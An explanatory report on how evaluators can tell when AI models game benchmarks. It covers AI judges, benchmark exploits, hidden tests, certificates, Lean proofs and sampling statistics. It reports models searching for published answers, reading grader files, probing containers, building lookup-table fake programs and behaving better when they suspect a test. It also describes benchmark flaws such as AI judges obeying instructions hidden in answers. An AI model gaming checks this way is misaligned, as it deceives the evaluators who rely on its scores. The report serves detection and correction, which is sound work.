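The weaker judges accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 would usually have told a non-expert checking a proof that a step was fine, even when it was wrong. The judges' ranking roughly matched their own ability to solve hard problems. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 62% of the wrong steps in its own solutions but only about 25% of those in the other two models' solutions, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

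The errors that judges accepted were often gaps in reasoning. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but showed it for only one input. An AI judge from ByteDance marked the step correct without mentioning the gap. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases but left one out, and the same judge accepted it.

Giving a judge more time to reason helped. One open model, gpt-oss-120B, rose from 61 to 75 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from a smaller model in the same family barely helped, which would make sense if those judgments tend to miss the same things.

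Pandit and colleagues also found that models usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, because a model that gets 70% of its steps right can judge 70% of them correctly by approving every one. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at mathematics and would probably catch more of these errors, but they would also have to check harder proofs with subtler errors.

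### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Outside mathematics, a judge also needs to know what a field considers normal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them published in *Nature Communications*. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code.

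The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms to be correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for the worst. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's. GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often about something important. The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do.

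The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that the AI reviewers did not know the norms of the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that the criticism was irrelevant because groups at CERN normally keep this material internal, which someone outside the field could not have known.

Other mistakes are easier to check. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, but the paper gave the correction and its equation. A non-expert can check for such a passage, at least once someone points to it.

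A clean report from AI reviewers is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Together, the three models raised only 59% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. Human reviewers miss a lot too, since one reviewer typically raised about a quarter of another's points. But a second human reviewer adds more than a second AI reviewer, because humans tend to miss different things from each other. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of the human pairs.

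These were real papers by human scientists, so the study doesn't measure how well AI reviewers spot faked agreement or invented data. It also evaluates the AI reviewers against the opinions of experts, who don't always agree.

### Who checks the judge?

Evaluators test AI judges against human labels, which are least reliable on the work where people most need a judge. METR (2025) had been using AI judges without a reliable set of examples to test them on, so it built one, MALT, from transcripts that people had reviewed by hand. RH-Detect then used MALT's labels as part of the standard it scores judges against. If MALT's labellers missed some subtle gaming, RH-Detect would count a judge that also missed it as correct.

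Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 gamed runs, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and human reviewers recognise all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. A judge flags 57 of the obvious runs and 10 of the subtle ones. Its hit rate is 95% when measured against the human labels (57 of 60), but its true hit rate is 67% (67 of 100). The ten subtle catches also count as false alarms, so an evaluator who adjusts the judge to match the labels will train it to ignore subtle gaming.

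High agreement with experts can also overstate an AI judge's ability. Kim and colleagues had two scientists independently rate 908 of the criticisms, and they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.9% on the same criticisms, but a judge that approved every criticism would have matched a given scientist about 89% of the time. This is because most of the criticisms were correct. Both scientists accepted 743 of them and both rejected only about 36. To find out whether the model can recognise a bad criticism, one would have to check how often it rejected the few that both scientists rejected.

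Using a second judge doesn't solve the problem. In BaitBench, the study of planted shortcuts, Prasad and colleagues used two judges, which agreed on 93.6% of all runs. Among the difficult cases that people also labelled, the judges agreed with each other on 23, but the human label matched theirs in only 18 of those. The counts don't show whether the judges or the people were wrong about the other five.

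Kezendirane avoided human labels by having a program replay each run, undo the suspected trick and check whether the score fell. This gives a firm answer, but only for tricks the designer can define and reverse automatically. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for a wrong physical assumption or a gap in a new proof, so those labels still depend on an expert finding the error.

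## Which checks work without knowing the subject?

A reviewer who can't follow a calculation can still run a test that would fail if the result were false. Certificates and machine-checked proofs give the strongest assurance because they confirm the result itself, but they are possible only for some tasks. Other checks work on more tasks but rule out only some kinds of gaming.

| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes | How it fails |
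|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun in a clean environment | The score doesn't depend on anything the evaluator removed | The evaluator knows where answers could leak from | The model remembers the answer from training |
| Hidden tests or private data | The output works on inputs the model has not seen | The hidden inputs resemble real use | The hidden tests have the same gaps as the visible ones |
| Changing what should not matter | The result doesn't hang on an irrelevant detail | The reviewer knows which details are irrelevant | A wrong method gives the same wrong answer every time |
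| Certificate | The result is correct | The certificate covers the whole claim | A copied answer passes too |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true | The formal statement says what its author meant | A valid proof of the wrong statement passes |
| Trap task | The model takes shortcuts in this setting | The model behaves the same way on ordinary tasks | The model recognises the trap |

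### Attacking the benchmark before scoring a model

An evaluator can look for ways to game a benchmark before any model takes it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool released in May 2026 that directs a coding agent to do this. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader relies on something the tested model can influence. It then checks the design for eight kinds of flaw known from past incidents. Finally, it tries to build a program that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, using only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

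BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing, desktop and command-line work. It built a working exploit for each benchmark, and nine of the exploits scored nearly 100% without solving any tasks.

Some of the eight kinds of flaw come from poor separation. The model shares an environment with the grader, can reach the answers, or has more permissions than it needs. In other cases, the grader runs the model's code or relies on reports that the model could have altered. SWE-bench, for example, relied on test results from inside the container where it ran the submitted code, and that code could change them. The remaining flaws are in the scoring itself, such as loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, and AI judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer.

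If a program that does no work gets full marks on a benchmark, full marks there don't show that a model did the work. Reviewers can draw this conclusion without understanding the flaw that let the program score. Wang and colleagues made the score BenchJack's target because a score is much easier to verify than a written report of a flaw.

The researchers also had BenchJack attack benchmarks repeatedly while patching the flaws it found. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks it could game fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of those, WebArena and OSWorld, it could no longer game any tasks within three rounds. A different attacker might still find a way in. Finding an exploit also doesn't show that any model has used it, so readers can't tell from the 219 flaws which published scores are wrong.

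### Clean environments and hidden tests

An evaluator can rerun either the model's output or its whole attempt. To rerun the output, the evaluator copies only the submitted program to a fresh machine and runs it there. This shows whether the program works without leftover files, stored results or an altered grader. To rerun the attempt, the evaluator blocks possible sources of the answer and gives the model the task again, as Cursor did when it blocked access to the web and the git history.

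The evaluator has to know what to block. In his audit of hacking tasks, Kouremetis found models searching the web for published solutions, reading answer files in the evaluation's own infrastructure and probing the metadata of their containers. Blocking the web would have stopped only the searches. When he made the instructions against cheating increasingly strict, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the infrastructure. Closing the most obvious route may therefore push a model towards one the evaluator has not thought of.

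A lower score on the rerun can also be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a five-point drop is very weak evidence of gaming.

Hidden tests have a similar statistical limit. Suppose a program fails on a share *q* of realistic inputs, and the evaluator draws *n* hidden tests at random from such inputs. Then

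chance of passing them all = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 30 hidden tests, a program that fails on half of all inputs has about one chance in a billion of passing. One that fails on 10% passes about 4% of the time, and one that fails on 1% passes 74% of the time. Hidden tests are therefore very good at exposing a table of stored answers but poor at exposing rare faults. A reviewer needs to see about 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that a program fails on less than 1% of inputs.

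Passing a test suite is evidence only about the kinds of input the suite contains. Claude's C compiler, for example, passed a suite that contained no invalid programs, but it still accepted invalid programs. On short programming problems, Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests caught little that an AI judge had missed. Hidden tests help more when the shortcut is in the data, as results on BaitBench's private data showed.

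Private data also lose value with use, because a developer who keeps the best-scoring of many versions is partly selecting for luck.

### Changing what should not matter

A reviewer who doesn't know how compilers work could expose Codex's lookup table by adding a comment to a test program, because a comment should not change what a program does. A reviewer can also reorder the rows of a dataset, rename the variables or convert metres to feet. In each case, the reviewer doesn't need to know the right answer, only that it should stay the same.

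Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a measurement, the Evaluator Stress Test. For written answers scored by an AI judge, the test makes five versions of each answer with a different format, for example with paragraphs turned into bullet points, and five with different wording or content but the same format. The judge scores them all. Let *F* be the average loss in score when the format changes and *K* the average loss when the content changes. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

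*G* = *F* / (*F* + *K*).

A high *G* suggests that the answer earned its score through formatting. In the paper's example of a sound answer, *F* is 0.08 and *K* is 0.15, so *G* is 0.35. Its example of gaming is a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points, which the judge scored 8.2 out of 10 and people scored 5.1. For that answer, *F* is 0.31 and *K* is −0.12, which is negative because changing the content raised the score. *G* is therefore about 1.6, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The test correctly flags the gamed answer in this example, but *G* doesn't reliably measure how much of a score came from formatting.

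Akter and colleagues compared the full method, which also uses two other detectors, with human labels on 1,200 examples. They report that 74.2% of its flags were correct (its precision) and that its hit rate was 78.6%. Those figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge they tested, and the averages across all eight are about 72% and 76%. They also applied the idea to agents in games and simulations, where an agent that scores well only under one exact setting of the physics has probably found a bug. Precision was 78.4% and the hit rate 81.7% on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts.

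About 17% of the written answers were gamed. If 2% were gamed instead, only about a fifth of the flags would be correct at the reported false alarm rate of 6.2%, so the test is better for choosing which results to examine than for rejecting them.

This check also depends on the changes really being irrelevant. Software checked whether each reformatted answer kept its meaning, and 5.8% of the answers failed. The false alarm rate in those cases was 18.3%, though a fallback procedure that could include human checks reduced it to 4.2%.

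In a technical field, it can take an expert to know what should not affect a result. Matthew Schwartz knew that Claude's prediction should not depend on an arbitrary scale in the calculation, but few people outside particle physics would have thought to vary it. Simpler changes, such as renaming the variables, would not have exposed the most serious error in that project, which was a formula from the wrong physical system. The formula gives the same wrong curve whatever the variables are called.

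### Certificates

Some claims take much less work to confirm than to produce. One example is the result of a matrix multiplication, which can be checked with Freivalds' test. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the standard way takes a billion multiplications, a thousand for each of the million entries in the result.

Suppose a model claims that *AB* = *C*. The reviewer picks a random column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and checks whether

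*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If the claim is true, the two sides always match. Computing both sides takes three products of a matrix and a column, each requiring a million multiplications, so one trial takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

Here is a small case with a wrong answer:

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    true AB = [19 22]    claimed C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]              [43 50]                [43 51]
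```

With *r* = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the test detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the test misses the error.

A wrong product has at most an even chance of passing a trial. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Row *i* of *Dr* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus a sum that does not involve *r*ⱼ. The two sides match only if this total is zero. Switching *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 independent trials, which together take 6% as much computation as a full multiplication.

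The reviewer must choose the random columns after the model has submitted *C*. A model that knew them in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passed.

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, such as arithmetic on whole numbers, but most scientific programs round every step to a fixed number of digits. The two sides of the test add numbers in a different order, so they usually differ slightly even when *C* is as accurate as it should be. If the entries of *A* and *B* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the computer keeps about seven digits, the entries of *A*(*Br*) are around 125,000. At that size, the computer can only store numbers about 0.008 apart, and two correct calculations can easily differ by that much or more.

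The reviewer therefore has to accept differences up to some tolerance *t*. If we ignore rounding in the test itself, each trial has at least an even chance of catching an entry that is wrong by more than 2*t*. Smaller errors may pass every time. Whoever chooses *t* needs to know how much rounding to expect and how much error the user can accept. If *t* is too large, a rough shortcut will pass.

Freivalds' test confirms that a matrix product is correct, but it doesn't show how the model got it. If o3 had copied a matrix from the grader's memory, the matrix would have passed all 20 trials. A secret flag on Cybench also works as a certificate, but it doesn't show how the model found the flag.

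### A result that was hard to find and easy to confirm

Certificates can be used for more than calculations. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that became standard in cryptography. Each curve came from a seed, a 160-bit number that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", so people looked for the exact phrase.

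In October 2026, an Anthropic team using Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes the program he wrote to check this. The generator produces the seed for the widely used P-256 curve when it starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate and discards those that don't give a valid curve. The 1,842nd candidate is the seed NIST published.

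Valsorda's output contains ten published seeds, and chance can't explain the matches. Trying 7,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 gives about 440 billion possible seeds. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ numbers of 160 bits, so if the theory were wrong, the search would produce a particular published seed with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁷. Anyone who can run the program can compare its output with the standard, without knowing what an elliptic curve is.

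The match doesn't explain why 11 of the program's 21 valid seeds were left out, and nobody has found a good reason. Reviewers would also need a cryptographer to explain what the finding means for security. Valsorda calculates that the NSA could have had barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. A technique that some researchers had worried about would have used 70, so he considers it ruled out.

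### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written as computer code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts is valid, however long it is and whoever wrote it.

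This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's two-line version looks right but says "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because a model could prove it and appear to have solved the real problem.

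An expert can spot Buzzard's error at a glance, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

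OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper answers an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A non-expert who reads that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the whole paper has been verified.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed, shows what a thorough check looks like. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

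A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The certification follows four questions from Buzzard's post:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file. This takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).
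3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A changed definition or an added assumption would be hard to find in 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. **Could a bug in the checker have let a false proof through?** Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the exported proof. They read it as plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

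The exported proof was 61.6 gigabytes. 新智元 reports that the checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes to check it, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people began to worry that an agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the required proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to, but he built the checker con-leche partly in response. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

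Only the first question needed number theorists, and they had answered it before the proof existed. A new benchmark problem usually has no vetted formal statement, so someone has to write one and an expert has to confirm that it matches what the designers meant. Otherwise a model could prove an unintended reading of the problem, as Aletheia often did with the Erdős problems.

A formal proof also doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. That help doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct, but a benchmark score for Claude would need a record of it.

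Outsiders can see whether a proof checker accepts a file, but prose proofs are much harder for them to assess. Torres also describes a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis that appeared at about the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Someone who doesn't know the mathematics can't tell whether such reports are right.

### Trap tasks, and models that recognise them

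A trap task, such as one of ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests, checks the model's behaviour instead of its results. Avoiding the trap is harder to interpret than falling for it, because the model may have detected it was being tested.

peralice tested this by adding one sentence to the start of a trap task's prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence did not forbid anything. Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice later became less sure how to interpret the result and changed the post's title. The model may, for example, have taken the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted.

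If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, ordinary trap results understate how often it cheats. Suppose it guesses correctly in a share *w* of runs without the extra sentence, and then takes the shortcut only 7% of the time. Let *u* be its rate when it suspects nothing. Then

34% = *w* × 7% + (1 − *w*) × *u*.

If it never guesses, *u* is 34%, and if it guesses in half the runs, *u* is 61%. The measured rate is the same in both cases, and nobody knows the true value of *w*.

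peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose grader had known weaknesses, and raised the target score so that honest work would not easily reach it. The model exploited the grader. peralice's tentative view is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does, although it cheated only a third as often on the traps. Someone choosing between the two models by their trap scores would have expected a much larger difference in ordinary work.

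Models seem increasingly aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity for signs that it thinks it is in a test. Those signs were connected to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so an evaluator can't correct a trap score for it.

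## How should scarce expert time be spent, and how should the score be reported?

An expert who has time to check only 50 results can still estimate how many of several hundred were gamed, if the 50 are chosen at random and the expert knows roughly what share of gamed results they would miss.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an expert reads *n* randomly chosen passes and finds no gaming. If the model gamed a share *g* of its passes and the expert's hit rate is *h*, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − *gh*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *g* gives

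95% upper limit on *g* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *h*).

If a reviewer checks 100 passes and finds no gaming, the upper limit on the gaming rate is 3% for a perfect reviewer and 6% for one who catches half of all gaming. Lowering the limit to 1% would take the second reviewer 600 clean passes, or 300 hours at half an hour each. Surgeons use the same rule with *h* = 1. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for judging the risk of a complication that no patient has had yet, in groups of more than 30.

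The formula treats passes as independent, but gaming often clusters in particular tasks. On CVE-Bench, CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few tasks. A sample of 100 passes from five tasks could miss a loophole in any other task, so the sample should cover as many tasks as possible.

### Correcting a score

If the expert does find gaming, the evaluator can estimate the solve rate:

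solve rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes gamed).

Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%, and an expert finds gaming in 10 of 50 randomly chosen passes. The estimated solve rate is 60% × 0.8 = 48%. With a sample this small, the true share of gamed passes could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, which puts the solve rate between about 40% and 53%. If the expert catches only half of all gaming, the 20% found means that 40% of passes were gamed, and the solve rate is about 36%, with a range of roughly 20% to 47%.

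Experts also flag some honest work. If *r* is the share of passes the expert flags and *f* the false alarm rate,

share of passes gamed = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

With a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the same 10 flags imply that 33% of passes were gamed and that the solve rate is 40%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which comes from medical testing, to AI judges that mark answers right or wrong. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 60% with this judge, and a model that is right 83% of the time would score 80%. To estimate the judge's two error rates, people label a set of answers that the judge has also marked. This set is usually small, which limits the precision of the corrected score. With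 100 correct and 100 wrong answers labelled, the 95% interval around the corrected score of 50% would run from about 41% to 59%, even if the judge marked millions of answers.

A weak judge makes this worse, because the correction divides by *h* − *f*. If that difference falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the uncertainty roughly triples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order.

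Assuming that the expert catches the same share of gamed passes for both models can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose models A and B each pass 60% of tasks, and an expert flags 20% of A's passes and 10% of B's. If the expert catches 80% of gamed passes for both models, A's solve rate is 45% and B's is 52.5%. But if B's gaming is subtler and the expert catches only a quarter of it, B's solve rate is 36%, which is lower than A's.

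### Measuring the reviewer with planted results

An evaluator can estimate an expert's hit rate by mixing results known to be gamed into the review pile without saying which they are. If the expert flags 30 of 40, the estimated hit rate is 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. In the running example, a 75% hit rate would put the solve rate at 44%. The evaluator can estimate the false alarm rate in the same way, using results known to be sound.

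Reviewing planted results also takes expert time. If the expert in this example can do 100 reviews, about 78 real passes and 22 planted ones would give the most precise estimate. The share of planted results should be smaller when gaming is rarer. The expert shouldn't know that share, because anyone who expects many planted results will look harder than usual.

The estimate is too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they often will be. Those taken from earlier runs are ones a reviewer has already managed to catch, and a trick inserted by hand may be cruder than one a model arrives at after hours of failed attempts. Researchers who compare fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs, have the same problem. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) notes that real bugs are hard to collect and that results on artificial ones may not reflect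 reality. If the expert catches 75% of planted gaming but only 50% of real gaming, the evaluator will publish a solve rate of 44% when the best estimate is 36%.

Better planted results come from runs whose flaws were exposed by something other than a reviewer. Codex's fake compiler, for example, failed every hidden test, so evaluators could tell it was worthless without noticing its lookup table. An evaluator could give an expert the compiler's code and visible test report, and see whether the expert objects.

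### Combining random and suspicious runs

Reviewing only random passes wastes time when gaming is rare, but reviewing only suspicious ones says nothing about the rest. An evaluator can do both by keeping the two groups separate. Suppose a model has 1,000 passes and an AI judge flags 100 of them. An expert reviews all 100, plus a random 100 of the other 900:

| Group | Passes | Reviewed | Found gamed | Estimated total gamed |
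|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 100 | 2 | 18 |
| All passes | 1,000 | 200 | 62 | 78 |

An estimated 7.8% of passes were gamed. Dividing the 62 gamed passes the expert found by the 200 reviewed would give 31%, which is too high because the expert deliberately included the most suspicious cases. Counting only confirmed flags would give 6%, which is too low because it leaves out gamed passes that weren't flagged. The expert found only two gamed passes among the 100 unflagged ones checked, so the true figure could be from about 6.5% to 12%, or higher if the expert missed some.

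The second row also shows how much the judge misses. Here its estimated hit rate is 60 out of 78, or 77%.

Reviewers without domain expertise can check some flags. For example, anyone can confirm that a model downloaded a published answer if the judge points to the right place in the transcript, which is why CAISI had its judges give message numbers. CAISI also recommends keeping the human verdicts so that evaluators can reuse them to test later versions of the judge. Experts' time is better spent on doubtful cases and on the unflagged sample, where no flag indicates what might be wrong and the expert may have to rederive the result.

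### Finding the questions worth an expert's time

Statistics can also direct experts to faulty benchmark questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) looks for questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across dozens of models. If a benchmark's average score measures one ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a grader that misreads answers.

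The team ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way and had people check the 50 most suspicious in each. At best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. One primary-school maths question had a correct key, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, the scanning software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions and a native speaker checked the Thai ones, but the team checked some questions, including ones on abstract algebra and econometrics, against public resources such as Wikipedia.

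The 84% is the share of faulty questions among those chosen as suspicious, not across the whole benchmark. The method misses faulty questions that produce no odd pattern, and it can flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, so the method can't be used on a new benchmark that few models have taken.

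Faulty questions can greatly distort a model's ranking. After an earlier clean-up of the maths benchmark GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. The errors had lowered a good model's score, and correcting only for gaming would have left it too low.

### An audit of every run

Kouremetis's audit of Cybench for the security company Dreadnode covered every run instead of a sample, with 1,518 attempts under three versions of the instructions. The analysis leaves out 23 runs in which one model did almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript to judge whether the model had cheated. A program then searched for commands and web queries that suggest cheating, partly because Claude had missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Claude reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any disagreements that remained.

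In the runs with no instruction against cheating, counting only clean passes cut the average score from 41.5% to 26.1% and separated models that had looked equal:

| Model | Passes out of 23 | Clean passes | Clean passes when told to solve the task legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

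Kouremetis estimates that chance alone can move a model's result by about four tasks, so GPT-5.5's rise from 15 to 17 could be due to chance. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 to 20 is much too large to explain that way. Its solve rate of 35% was accurate for clean passes but understated its ability, because it had cheated on many tasks it could solve without cheating.

The solve rates could be wrong in either direction. A run counted as cheated if the model searched for a published solution, even if the search found nothing and the model then did the work itself. The study also accepted a run as clean whenever neither the judge nor the program flagged it. A specialist could have read a random sample of the 132 clean passes to estimate how much cheating both had missed. It is also debatable whether searching the web was cheating in the first set of runs, since the instructions for those runs didn't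 forbid it.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

METR faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
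| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure or as success requires an assumption about whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out assumes that they resemble the ones that remain, and here it also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The highest figure was also far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR therefore considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

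The same choice matters less in Dreadnode's results. Counting cheated passes as failures gives a solve rate of 26%, counting them as successes gives 41.5%, and leaving out every run with attempted cheating gives 39%. Dreadnode also did reruns with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, and the average solve rate in those was 36%. When a model has gamed many tasks, an evaluator learns more from a rerun that discourages or blocks the gaming than from any rule for scoring the original runs.

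### NIST's recommended practices

The advice CAISI published for NIST, which it calls preliminary, is to review transcripts, to close loopholes and state clear rules, and to agree on the conditions for each benchmark.

Evaluators can close loopholes by restoring the test files before grading, adding tests the model can't see, and deleting git histories that contain the fix. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. For hacking tasks, it allows models to install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites, because blocking legitimate tools would understate what a model can do.

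Rules can be too strict or too loose, and CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench were both. They banned looking up further details of the flaw being tested, although human researchers would normally download and study the software's source code. They also didn't state that the model had to use that flaw. Under the new instructions, the model may read the source code but may not look up ready-made attacks, and it is warned that crashing the server by other means counts as failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's AI judges.

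Evaluators then have to enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will score higher. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs afterwards. If they are common, a judge should check every run as part of the scoring and mark violations as failures. The METR result is a reason to be careful with both options, since either can change the score a lot when cheating is frequent.

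CAISI wants benchmark designers to publish which tools and what internet access a model should have, and to supply the intended solutions in a form that AI judges can read. Designers may need to release those solutions only on request to keep them out of training data.

### What to publish with a score

Most published scores come with much less information than this. Kouremetis checked the reports of the four developers in the study that evaluate hacking ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found no mention of auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic did exclude cheated runs from the software engineering scores in its report on Claude Opus 4.7.

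A useful report on the running example would fit in a paragraph:

> The model passed 300 of 500 tasks (60%), with one attempt at each and no internet access. A specialist spent about 40 minutes reading the full transcript of each of 50 randomly chosen passes and judged 10 to be gamed. The specialist also caught 30 of 40 planted cases of gaming. If gamed passes count as failures, the estimated solve rate is 44% (95% interval: about 32% to 51%). This assumes that the specialist flagged no honest work and that real gaming is as easy to spot as the planted cases.

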